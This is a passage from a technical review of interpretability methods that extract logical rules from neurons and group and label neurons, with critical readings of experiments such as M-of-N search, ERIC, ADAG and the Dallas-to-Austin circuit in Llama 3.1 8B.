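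These networks were unusually easy to explain. Towell and Shavlik built them from rules written by biologists and assumed that every unit is either fully on or fully off.

### A search over rules for deep networks

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, adapted M-of-N rules to networks with continuous activations. Their method writes a rule for one target neuron at a time, using the neurons that feed it directly:

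1. Run the network on a sample of examples and record the activations and predicted labels.
2. Choose a threshold for the target neuron. This defines the head, $H$.
3. Choose a threshold for each upstream neuron, to give one literal per neuron.
4. Negate the literal if the neuron's weight to the target is negative.
5. Order the literals by the absolute size of their weights.
6. For every $N$ and every $M$ up to $N$, test the rule "at least $M$ of the first $N$ literals". Also test the rules that are always true and always false.
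7. Keep the rule with the lowest loss.

The thresholds come from *information gain*, which measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about something else. If $Y$ is the network's predicted label and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, the gain from splitting target neuron $h$ at $\theta$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}(\theta)=\mathcal{H}(Y)-P(h>\theta)\,\mathcal{H}(Y\mid h>\theta)-P(h\le\theta)\,\mathcal{H}(Y\mid h\le\theta).$$

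The method picks the $\theta$ with the largest gain. For the upstream neurons, it does the same with $H$ in place of the label. Each upstream threshold is therefore the most informative one about the target, but the target's own threshold depends on the network's output. Someone studying the target for its own sake might prefer another threshold, such as one that separates its strong activations from the rest.

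For each feature map in a convolutional layer, the method picks the position with the largest information gain and writes one rule for the whole map.

The loss combines error and complexity. If $R(x)$ is the rule's answer on example $x$, and $N(x)$ is 1 when the target is really on and 0 otherwise, the error over a test set $I$ is

$$E(R)=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I}|R(x)-N(x)|.$$

This is one minus the fidelity. Complexity is the length of the rule when written out as an OR of ANDs. An M-of-N rule becomes $\binom{N}{M}$ ANDs of $M$ literals each, so its length is $M\binom{N}{M}$. Odense and d'Avila Garcez take the logarithm and divide by the largest value possible with $n$ upstream neurons:

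$$C(R)=\frac{\log\big(M\binom{N}{M}\big)}{\log\big(k\binom{n}{k}\big)},\qquad k=\Big\lceil\frac{n+1}{2}\Big\rceil .$$

The loss is then

$$L(R)=E(R)+\beta\,C(R),$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours shorter rules.

Ordering the literals makes the search feasible. With 25 upstream neurons, there are about 420 million ways to choose a subset and a value of $M$, but only 325 if the subset must consist of the first $N$ literals in the order. The rules are also independent of one another, so computers can test them in parallel.

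### Two examples from the paper

In the first example, the target has two binary inputs with weights of 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 1. The second weight is negative, so its literal is negated, and the rule under test is

$$H\leftarrow 1\text{-of-}\{x_1,\ \neg x_2\}.$$

The pre-activation is positive for all four combinations of inputs, so the target is always on. The rule is false only when $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, where the pre-activation is 0.5, so it is wrong for one of the four combinations and its error is 0.25. The rule's length is $1\times\binom{2}{1}=2$, the maximum for two inputs, so its complexity is 1 and its loss is $0.25+\beta$.

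This illustrates the formulas, but the search wouldn't choose this rule. The rule that is always true has no error and no complexity, so it scores best at any value of $\beta$.

The second example is a real neuron in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing (the Fashion-MNIST dataset). It reads a 5-by-5 patch of pixels near the edge of the picture, and the method counts it as on when its activation is at least 0.0004. Odense and d'Avila Garcez found three rules for it as they raised the complexity penalty. The complexities here follow from their formula with 25 inputs:

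| Rule | Error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 2.5% | 0.49 |
| 3-of-4 | 4.3% | 0.14 |
| 1-of-1 | 13% | 0 |

The paper prints these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they are almost certainly fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. For the final layer of another network, the text gives an average error of 0.013%, but the accompanying table gives an accuracy of 98.7%, which is an error of 1.3%, or 0.013 as a fraction. The penalties also support this reading. If the errors are fractions, the 3-of-4 rule scores better than the other two when $\beta$ is between about 0.05 and 0.63, which fits the description of that rule's penalty as mild. If they were true percentages, the 1-of-1 rule would score best at any $\beta$ above about 0.006, far below the values of 0.1 to 1 used elsewhere in the paper.

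The 3-of-4 rule seems the best of the three for a human reader. Its error rate is 1.8 percentage points higher than that of the 5-of-13 rule, which covers 1,287 combinations of five pixels. But these error rates are hard to judge without knowing how often the neuron is on, which the paper doesn't report. If the neuron were on for 87% of the examples, a rule that is always true would be as accurate as the 1-of-1 rule.

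The neuron also shows the drawback of choosing the target's threshold based on the network's output. Its information gain was the highest in its feature map, but only 0.015. Ten equally common labels have an entropy of about 3.3 bits, so knowing whether this neuron is on gives almost no information about the label. The threshold is therefore a nearly arbitrary definition of "on".

### When ordering by weight finds the best rule

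Odense and d'Avila Garcez state that ordering by weight finds the best M-of-N rule if all the inputs can take the same values and every combination can occur. For on-off inputs with all combinations equally common, we can show this by swapping literals. Suppose a rule includes one literal but leaves out another with a larger weight. Swapping them changes the rule's output only when exactly one of the two is true. In those cases, the target is at least as likely to be on when the literal with the larger weight is the true one, so the swap can't increase the error.

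Real upstream neurons rarely meet these conditions. In the example neuron, $a$ has the smallest weight but by far the largest range. Ordering by weight gives $B$, $\neg C$, $A$, so the search can use $A$ only in a rule with all three literals. With $\beta=0.1$ it returns 2-of-$\{A,B,\neg C\}$, which is wrong on one of the eight combinations and has the maximum complexity of 1. The rule $H\leftarrow A$ is also wrong on one combination and has a complexity of 0, but the search never tests it. Ordering by each weight times the upstream neuron's range would put $A$ first.

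Correlated inputs cause trouble even when every neuron has the same range. Suppose a target is on when

$$1.2p+1.1q+r>1.5,$$

where each input is 0 or 1 and exactly one of $p$ and $q$ is on at any time. These two always contribute about the same total, so the target is on exactly when $r$ is. The best rule is $H\leftarrow r$. The search can't reach $r$ without including $p$ and $q$, so it returns 2-of-$\{p,q,r\}$. This rule is always right, but it is as complex as possible and gives the false impression that $p$ and $q$ matter. If $r$ is on half the time and $\beta$ is above 0.5, the search gives up on this rule and returns one that is no better than chance.

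An earlier method, described in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (Alexander and Mozer, 1994), also relied on the largest weights. It compared a neuron's weights with the idealised weights of each possible rule and chose the closest match. When inputs are −1 or +1, it needed to consider only the rules built from the largest weights, which cut the candidates for a ten-input neuron from 393,660 to 30. This shortcut isn't enough when inputs are 0 or 1. Alexander and Mozer also noted that a single neuron can compute some functions that no plain M-of-N rule expresses, such as "$x$ and (either $y$ or $z$)", which is the form of the exact rule for the example neuron. They handled such cases by nesting one rule inside another.

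Attribution scores can supply both the order and the signs when weights don't help, either because the upstream neuron isn't in the adjacent layer or because the target is a gated neuron with two sets of input weights. But if a neuron's score is positive on some inputs and negative on others, neither the literal nor its negation will describe it well. Restricting the search to neurons that have already passed the faithfulness and completeness tests also helps, because it leaves fewer correlated neurons that could displace the important ones.

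### Comparison with an optimal rule learner

Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their search with CORELS to find out how much accuracy the shortcut loses. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) introduced CORELS, an algorithm that learns a list of if-then rules and certifies that no other list would achieve a better balance of accuracy and length. It avoids testing every list by proving that large groups of lists aren't optimal.

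The experiments used small networks trained on datasets of car evaluations, *E. coli* proteins and DNA promoters. Each row below pairs rules of roughly similar complexity, which is shown in brackets. Accuracy means agreement with the network's neurons.

| Neurons explained | CORELS | M-of-N search |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, layer 1 | 93.4% (0.124), 1 s | 90.3% (0.131), 1 s |
| Cars, layer 1, shorter rules | 87.3% (0.040), 1,800 s | 85.4% (0.031), 1 s |
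| Cars, layer 2 | 99.05% (0.053), 1 s | 98.4% (0.057), 1 s |
| Cars, layer 2, longer rules | 99.42% (0.079), 1 s | 98.6% (0.069), 1 s |
| *E. coli* | 91.6% (0.165), 1 s | 89.4% (0.132), 1 s |
| *E. coli*, longer rules | 92.6% (0.287), 10 s | 90.2% (0.189), 1 s |
| DNA promoters | Ran out of memory | 89% (0.239), 700 s |

The paper calls the M-of-N rules only marginally worse. That is fair in percentage points, but their error rate in the first row is 9.7% against 6.6%, which is nearly 50% higher. The search's advantage is that it still works when CORELS becomes too slow or runs out of memory, as happened here with a network of only 25 hidden neurons.

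The rule list CORELS finds is also optimal only among lists within the limits its user sets. In several of these runs, each condition was limited to one literal. Expressing a good M-of-N rule might take a very long list, so these results don't show how close the search came to the best M-of-N rule.

### ERIC: decision trees between layers

Townsend and colleagues took a different approach with ERIC, which learns the rules from activations and never looks at the weights. Its units are whole kernels. If $A_{i,k}$ is the feature map of kernel $k$ for picture $i$, the kernel counts as on when the sum of the map's absolute values is above its average over the $n$ training pictures:

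$$\lVert A_{i,k}\rVert_1>\theta_k,\qquad \theta_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert A_{i,k}\rVert_1 .$$

ERIC then works back from the output. For each unit in a layer, it builds a *decision tree*, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about which kernels in the previous layer are on. At each step, it chooses the question that best separates pictures where the unit is on from those where it is off. It stops when the tree reaches a set depth or when a branch would contain too small a share of the pictures. Each path from the first question to an "on" answer becomes a rule, and the unit is treated as off unless one of its rules applies. Finally, ERIC merges rules that differ only in whether one particular kernel is on or off.

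Each path in a tree is an AND, so a tree needs few paths when a few kernels are decisive but many when the outcome depends on many kernels that each count a little. A 3-of-4 rule needs four ANDs, and the 5-of-13 rule above needs 1,287.

Townsend and colleagues applied ERIC to the image classifier VGG-16, which they had trained on photographs of road scenes. To tell desert roads, forest roads and streets apart, ERIC needed 25 rules about 33 of the 512 kernels in the last convolutional layer. The rules classified 90.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 94.7% for the network. The researchers then named each kernel by looking at the ten pictures that activated it most, which turned the first rule into

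$$\text{Crowd}\wedge\neg\text{Grass}\rightarrow\text{street}.$$

Townsend and colleagues argue that the rule is reasonable for a network trained only on these three kinds of scene, because people rarely appear on the desert and forest roads. It would be unreliable more generally, since crowds gather in many places without grass. The network and the rule both gave "street" for one test picture of a forest road with people and no visible grass. This is some evidence that the rule reflects the network's behaviour, but it is a single hand-picked case.

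The names make the rule look more precise than it is. The name "crowd" comes from the kernel's ten strongest activations, but the literal is true whenever the kernel's activation is above its average, so it may be true for many pictures without a crowd. Likewise, "not grass" means that the grass kernel's activation is below average, so the picture may still contain grass.

The negation also doesn't show that the grass kernel inhibits the street output. In ERIC, a negated literal means only that streets were more common among the training pictures on which the kernel was off, whereas in Odense and d'Avila Garcez's method it corresponds to a negative weight. The street output might depend on another kernel that tends to be active on the same pictures, and not on the grass kernel. We could test this by switching the grass kernel on in street pictures and checking whether the street output falls.

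*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2023) replaced ERIC's trees with an algorithm that learns general rules with exceptions. It also names the kernels automatically, by checking which labelled objects in annotated pictures overlap with their activations. For the same three road scenes, it needed 13 rules with 26 conditions, while ERIC needed 25 rules with 127 conditions. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 92%, but some of the improvement may come from its network, which was pretrained on a large image collection, unlike ERIC's. With ten kinds of scene, NeSyFOLD's rules agreed with the network only 23% of the time, and ERIC's only 39%.

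Padalkar and colleagues also used kernels from a network trained on deserts, highways and lakes to write a new rule by hand, that sand and water together mean a beach. The rule recognised 69% of 1,000 beach pictures, which suggests that the kernels respond to roughly what they are named after. But they tested it only on beach pictures, so it isn't clear how often it would mistake a sandy lakeshore for a beach.

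### Rules for attention in transformers

In a language model, a rule also has to account for token position, because an attention head can bring in information from any earlier token. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wrote rules for SAE features on the output of attention heads in GPT-2 small. These rules help cover what methods such as RelP leave out by freezing the attention pattern.

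Two scores determine when such a target feature is active. If $d_j$ is the vector of upstream feature $j$ and $u$ is the vector with which the target reads the head's output, the scores are

$$\text{value}(k)=d_k^{\top}W_V^{\top}u,\qquad \text{attn}(q,k)=d_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,d_k,$$

where $W_V$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weight matrices. The value score measures how much feature $k$ excites the target if the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly feature $q$ at the current token draws attention to feature $k$ at an earlier one. Three types of rule follow:

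- A *skip-gram rule* applies when both scores are high. One target is active when "If" appears somewhere before "then".
- An *absence rule* applies when an earlier feature draws attention but doesn't excite the target. Attention weights add up to 1, so this feature takes attention away from the ones that would.
- A *counting rule* applies when the outcome depends on how often something appears. One target tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times.

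The clearest absence rule concerns a target that is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If the address contains "twitter", the target activates much more weakly. The value score of "twitter" is almost zero (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), but its attention score is higher (0.097 against 0.079). So "twitter" weakens the target mainly by drawing attention away from "://". Someone looking only at the texts that activate this target most would probably conclude that it detects web addresses and miss the exception.

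The 24,576 upstream features form about 600 million pairs, so Friedman and colleagues kept only the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 that draw the most attention to it. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient. The final rule is a 1-of-N rule whose conditions are pairs, and it predicts that the target is active if any of the top pairs appears in the text.

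About 100 pairs were enough to describe most of the features well. This makes for a long rule, but its conditions don't interact, so a reader can consider each one separately. The test was fairly easy because it compared each target's strongest activations with randomly chosen texts on which the target didn't activate. Few of those texts would be similar enough to the active ones to show that a rule is too broad.

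The evidence for absence rules is stronger because it includes an intervention. For first-layer features, the researchers took texts containing a skip-gram pattern and added the distracting word at the front. Each added copy lowered the target's average activation further.

These rules cover attention features but not MLP neurons, which Friedman and colleagues leave to other methods. The rules also assume that the same features draw attention and excite the target. This assumption fails for a head that copies whatever adjective comes just before the current token, because the adjective's position draws the attention but its meaning excites the target.

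### Rules as sufficient conditions

A rule can also come from intervening on the model instead of observing it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, looked for a small set of units that guarantees a language model's next token however the prompt changes. They define the precision of a rule $r$ for a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathrm{Prec}(r,x)=P_{x'}\big[f(x'\mid do(r))=f(x)\big],$$

where $x'$ is an altered version of the prompt, $f$ gives the model's next token, and $do(r)$ means forcing the units in the rule to fixed values. The search adds units in order of their attribution scores, keeping each one that raises precision, until precision reaches 0.9. It then removes any unit it can do without. To explain a hidden neuron, a researcher could use "the target is on" in place of the next token.

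On a task of classifying film reviews with Gemma 2 2B, the rules contained 1.5 units on average and had a precision of 92%. Forcing the three units with the highest attribution scores gave only 46%, and forcing the top ten gave 31%. High attribution therefore doesn't make a set of units sufficient. (The 92% itself is less informative, since the search continues until it reaches 90%.)

However, Yu and colleagues set each unit to 6.5 times the highest activation they recorded for it, a value the model may never produce on its own. Their rules show that one or two units can control the output when set high enough, which is useful for steering a model, but they don't show that those units normally determine the output. A rule meant as an explanation should hold at activations the model reaches on its own.

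### Checking a rule

Rules are usually tested by their fidelity, the share of inputs on which they agree with the network. If a target is on for 2% of inputs, a rule that is always false has a fidelity of 98%, so it is better to report fidelity separately for inputs on which the target is on and off. Fidelity also depends on how inputs that no rule covers are counted. Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, count a rule set as agreeing with the network whenever no rule applies. Fidelity alone would then be misleading, so they also report how often no rule applies.

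A rule that is right on every test input may still fail on others. *Prophecy* (2025) is a tool that uses decision trees to learn rules about on-off neuron activations, and it can also try to prove them. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) studies the computational complexity of deciding whether a rule holds in a network.

Some researchers avoid the problem by changing the network. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) describes networks designed so that, under certain conditions, each neuron is exactly equivalent to a logical formula. It argues that rules extracted from an ordinary network after training never match the network exactly. Redesigning the network isn't an option when the target neuron is in an existing model, so the rule has to be reported with a measure of how far it departs from the neuron's behaviour.

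## Grouping and describing the selected neurons

The selected neurons are identified only by a layer and a number, such as neuron 8079 in layer 23. To make the list readable, researchers group neurons that have the same function, often calling the groups *supernodes*, and give each group a short description. A polysemantic target needs an extra step first, because each of its meanings can have different upstream causes.

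### Splitting the target's behaviour

NeurFlow handles polysemantic targets by splitting their top image patches into clusters. Cao and colleagues represent each of the top 50 patches, $v$, by the average activation of every feature map in the preceding layer:

$$r(v)=\big[\mathrm{mean}(\phi_1(v)),\ \ldots,\ \mathrm{mean}(\phi_m(v))\big].$$

Here $\phi_i(v)$ is the $i$-th of the layer's $m$ feature maps. The method starts with each patch in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. It picks the number of clusters that gives the best *silhouette score*, which compares how close each patch is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster. For the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, we expect cats and cars to form separate clusters because they activate different upstream neurons.

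Each upstream neuron $s$ then gets a separate weight for each cluster $V_{a,j}$ of target $a$:

$$w(a,s,V_{a,j})=\frac{T(a,s,V_{a,j})}{\sum_{s'\in S_a}\big|T(a,s',V_{a,j})\big|}.$$

$T$ is the neuron's integrated-gradients score summed over the patches in the cluster, and $S_a$ is the set of core concept neurons, usually 16. Within a cluster, the absolute weights add up to 1. With three made-up upstream neurons, the result might look like this:

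| Upstream neuron | Score on cats | Score on cars | Score on all patches | Weight for cats | Weight for cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Diagonal edges | −2 | 2 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.2 |

The edge neuron inhibits the target on cats and excites it on cars, so its scores cancel over all patches. The separate weights show both effects. However, NeurFlow selects the core concept neurons by their scores on all patches before it splits the patches, so it would drop the edge neuron before giving it any weights. Selecting neurons separately for each cluster would avoid this.

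The clustering also counts every upstream neuron equally, whether or not it affects the target. Patches could therefore end up in different clusters because their backgrounds differ, even if the target doesn't respond to the background.

### Neuron groups and the bee example

NeurFlow groups the upstream neurons in a similar way. It splits each neuron's top patches into clusters, then compares these clusters across neurons. Two neurons belong to the same group if they share a cluster, so a neuron with two meanings can belong to two groups. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, then names each group from its patches.

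Cao and colleagues used these groups to find out why the image classifier ResNet50 mistakes some pictures for bees. Kim and colleagues had already looked for common words in captions of such pictures and suggested that flower petals bias the network towards "bee". In a late layer, NeurFlow found three groups of neurons behind the bee output, which responded to pink petals, green backgrounds and bees.

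To measure how strongly a picture activates a group, Cao and colleagues divide each neuron's activation by its maximum and take the geometric mean, so a single inactive neuron brings the group's score close to zero. Most of the misclassified pictures scored highly for petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers masked these groups, the network no longer predicted "bee", while masking random neurons hardly changed the probabilities. They also checked the group names by finding the pictures whose bee score dropped most when they masked each group, and these pictures did contain the feature the group was named after.

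This is good evidence that the two groups contribute to the mistakes, but weaker evidence that petals themselves do, because neurons in the petal group may have other meanings, and masking removes those too. Editing the petals out of the pictures would be a more direct test. Random neurons are also a weak baseline. Groups from NeuCEPT, an older method for finding neurons important to the output, also changed the bee prediction, but unlike NeurFlow's groups, they had no effect on the predictions for bald eagles and great white sharks.

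### The Texas circuit

Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by hand in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer in two steps, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had found learned features for both steps in a different model, and Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether they could find the same steps in raw neurons.

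Each of the 257 neurons above their RelP threshold (they had excluded 12 others by hand) already had a description from earlier work, in which a language model wrote 20 candidates and a second model picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Guided by these descriptions, Arora and colleagues picked their 23 neurons and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
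|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| State | 6 | Statehood; the word "state" in several languages |
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C.; the word "capital" in several languages |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that call for the name of a capital |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The group names describe what the neurons do in this question better than what they do in general. Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and one "say Austin" neuron seems to concern a sound or spelling.

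To test the groups, the researchers *steered* them, multiplying the activations in one group by a number between −4 and 4. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, 0 sets the activations to zero, and a negative number reverses their signs. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the new answers fitted the groups' proposed roles. When they suppressed "Texas", for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This suggests that the "Texas" neurons supply the state while other neurons make the answer a capital.

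The "state" neurons had all passed the attribution threshold, but they did not change the answer. This may be because other neurons carry the same information and act as backups. The group may also affect the answer's probability without changing which answer ranks first.

Choosing the multiplier freely makes an effect easier to find, especially with multipliers as extreme as −4. Steering random groups drawn from the other 234 neurons, with the multiplier chosen just as freely, would show how much of the effect depends on the grouping.

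A second experiment steered only neuron 8079 in layer 23, the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group. This neuron responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The experiment used one fixed set of multipliers, from 0 to 2, on 50 questions of the same kind. On most questions, steering the neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This fits the two-step account, since the model seems to have the state available and to need this neuron to turn it into a capital.

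### Grouping neurons by what drives them and what they do

Choosing 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions leaves 234 unexplained, and could make even a messy circuit look orderly. *ADAG* (April 2026), by the same team, replaces the hand-picking with a calculation. For each neuron on each prompt, it computes an *attribution profile* made of two lists:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i},\qquad \mathrm{Contrib}_j=m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}.$$

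Here $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ is the model's initial representation of token $i$, and $y_j$ is the model's score for a possible next token $j$. The gradients come from RelP. The first list measures how much each token in the prompt contributes to the neuron, and the second measures how much the neuron contributes to each possible answer.

ADAG then groups neurons in four steps:

1. For two neurons on the same prompt, compute the cosine similarity of their input lists, $p$, and of their output lists, $q$. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists with the same proportions and −1 for exact opposites.
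2. Set negative values to 0 and take the harmonic mean, $2pq/(p+q)$.
3. Average the result over all prompts on which both neurons are in the circuit.
4. Use spectral clustering, which looks for sets of neurons with strong similarities to one another. The researchers set the number of clusters by hand.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Their input similarity might be 0.9 and their output similarity −0.8, which is set to 0 because it is negative. The harmonic mean is then 0, so they have no direct similarity, whereas an ordinary average of 0.9 and 0 would be 0.45. Grouping them would be a mistake because steering them together would cancel their effects.

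When ADAG grouped the neurons from the state-capital questions into 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. With k-means, a standard clustering method, about 10% of pairs did. But ADAG's clusters had a silhouette score of only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1. Many neurons must therefore lie near the border between clusters, and changing the number of clusters could easily move them to another cluster.

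Applying ADAG to a single target neuron requires an adjustment. If the target's activation replaces the scores for possible answers, each output list has only one entry, and the cosine similarity of two numbers is always 1 or −1 (unless one is 0). The output list would then show only whether a neuron excites or inhibits the target, and the rest of the grouping would depend on the inputs. Using the target's activation at several token positions would give more detail.

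### Writing and scoring the descriptions

ADAG uses language models to describe each cluster. An *explainer* takes the prompts with the influential tokens marked and proposes descriptions of what activates the cluster. A *simulator* predicts the attribution scores from each description and the unmarked prompts. ADAG keeps the description for which the predictions correlate best with the real scores. It describes the cluster's effect on the output in the same way, and another model condenses the two descriptions into a label of a few words.

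The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups made by hand for the Texas circuit. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction:

| Group | Input: expert | Input: model | Output: expert | Output: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
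| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The language models' descriptions scored about as well as the expert's for inputs and better for outputs. However, the models' score is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same simulator that did the scoring. For outputs, the explainer and simulator were also the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which may be better at interpreting its own phrasing. Scoring the descriptions on new prompts would make the comparison fairer.

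ADAG's steering test is stricter than the one for the hand-made groups, because it sets every cluster to zero instead of choosing a multiplier. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Three clusters had effects that matched their labels:

- Without "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%.
- Without "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
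- Without "not[southern capitals]", a cluster that suppresses such answers, "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

Most of the other clusters made little difference. Many had labels about other states, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids", and removing that cluster left "Austin" at 96.1%.

The same method can help to explain failures. *ADAG* examines 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. The original prompt produced harmful advice in 28% of responses. Silencing a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons triggered by the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Silencing a third cluster, "urgent medication reminders", reduced it to zero, but that cluster seems to control instruction-following in general, so its label is a misleading guide to why the harmful advice stopped.

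### Describing first and grouping afterwards

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, grouped transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B with a simpler method that needs no attribution profiles. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that strongly activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into groups, starting with the 50 most influential features, assigning the rest in batches, and finally merging or dropping groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features, whereas a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate a graph fully.

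In a test on 100 questions about capitals, half involving a US state and half a country, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97. In two of the other three, the method missed relevant features that were present, and in the third there were none. Silencing the intermediate group generally made the correct answer less likely, and doubling it made the answer more likely.

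Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. A language model was given a group's description and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to that group. It succeeded 93% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human groups, compared with 10% for guessing. This test favours the automatic method, which forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions, while people also consider where features are and how they connect. In a test that used the original texts instead, the scores were almost equal, at 83% and 82%.

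The researchers then ran the method on raw neurons for the same 100 questions, describing the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately. GPT-5 mini put 21.6% of the neurons into groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, it formed a Vermont group from the features but not from the neurons. Many neurons therefore seem to lack a clear meaning that fits the question.

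The percentages exaggerate the difference, though. Patel and colleagues gave the model about 148 neurons per question but only 45 features, so the neuron list probably included more units with less influence. Similar numbers of neurons (32) and features (27) ended up in groups. The method also relies on each unit's strongest activations in general text, which may suit transcoder features better than polysemantic neurons. ADAG could form a "Dallas Texas" cluster from raw neurons by using their behaviour on the questions themselves, although in a larger model.

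### Where descriptions go wrong

Strong activations can be misleading about a unit's role even when its meaning is clear. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature that probably predicts the word "capital", although its activation on "is" in the Dallas prompt might suggest that it detects "is". On five related prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", usually just before "capital". Their method tests each feature on a few such *probe prompts* and uses fixed rules to name and group it.

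NeurFlow's group names also rest on strong activations alone, a limitation that Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

Descriptions can also be accurate but too coarse to explain the computation. Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 addition problems. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers by two parallel routes, one for the exact digits and one for the rough size of the answer. But only 12 of the 1,885 group names referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most named a symbol in the problem, such as "plus sign", or a general category of numbers, such as "year digits". These groups still scored 87% on the test of matching features to groups, which suggests that the test measures whether a group is coherent, not whether it explains the computation.

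*ADAG* gives more specific results for addition in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, perhaps because it compares neurons across 10,000 addition problems rather than describing them from general text. One of its 256 clusters, "sums near 42", contributes mainly when the answer is around 40 or 140. On 18 + 24, silencing a cluster for even sums gave the odd answers 41 and 43 probabilities of 2.8% and 1.5%, which fits its label. But no cluster changed the top answer when the researchers silenced it or doubled its activations, so the labels describe what the clusters contribute to the sum without identifying a step the model depends on.

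The labels can also vary. For the state-capital questions, *ADAG* lists one cluster as "not[Warwick geography]" in one table and "not[factual answers]" in another. In the larger model Qwen3 32B, silencing a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. Austin doesn't begin with S, so the cluster seems to deal with capitals in general. Reading the full descriptions and example texts is safer than relying on a label of three or four words.

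Good automatic scores don't rule out such mistakes. Birardi and Paulo cite research by Heap and colleagues in which the usual scores for feature descriptions were similar for trained models and models with random weights. They therefore tested groups by trying to replace one answer with another. For each of the 49 states other than Texas, they suppressed that state's features and amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin, then checked whether the model answered "Austin". The features to suppress always came from their automatic method. The swap worked for 40 states when the features to amplify also came from that method, and for 38 when they came from a human annotation.

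Random features never produced the swap, and a set chosen only for its high influence produced it for at most 6 states. The comparison with the high-influence set is the most useful because it separates the effect of grouping by meaning from the effect of steering influential features. The main result benefited from a generous procedure that tried several combinations of groups and adjusted the strength when a swap failed. When both sets of features came from the automatic method, success varied between subjects, from 78% for books and their authors to 19% for paintings and their painters. A similar test for a hidden target neuron would amplify the upstream group for one of the target's meanings and check whether the target responds as it does to real examples of that meaning.

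## How the choice of layer changes the rules and explanations

"Choosing a layer" can mean three things. A researcher can choose the target's layer, for example by deciding whether to explain InceptionV1's car neuron or a wheel detector in an earlier layer. They can choose the source layer, for example by deciding whether to explain the car neuron by nearby window and wheel detectors or by edge detectors several layers back. They can also chain layers together, explaining the car neuron by wheel detectors and the wheel detectors by edge detectors, and then have to decide where to stop.

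Most layer-by-layer experiments vary only one of these choices, and their results may not hold for the others. If a late layer's neurons predict the network's answer well, they are a good source of rules about the answer, but their own behaviour may still be hard to explain.

### Changing the target's layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez varied which layer the target neuron was in and always built the rule from the layer just before it. They trained three networks on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). Each had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 8 feature maps, followed by a layer of 128 neurons with no nonlinear function and an output layer with one neuron per digit. One network used ReLU in its convolutional layers, and another used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They trained the third network's first three layers without labels, as part of an autoencoder, and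 then trained its output layer separately.

The test of the M-of-N rules used 5,000 pictures and gave every rule the network's real activations, so a mistake at one layer couldn't affect the next. The input counts below follow from the networks' design, and the exact count for layer 3 depends on how the convolutional layers treat the picture's edges.

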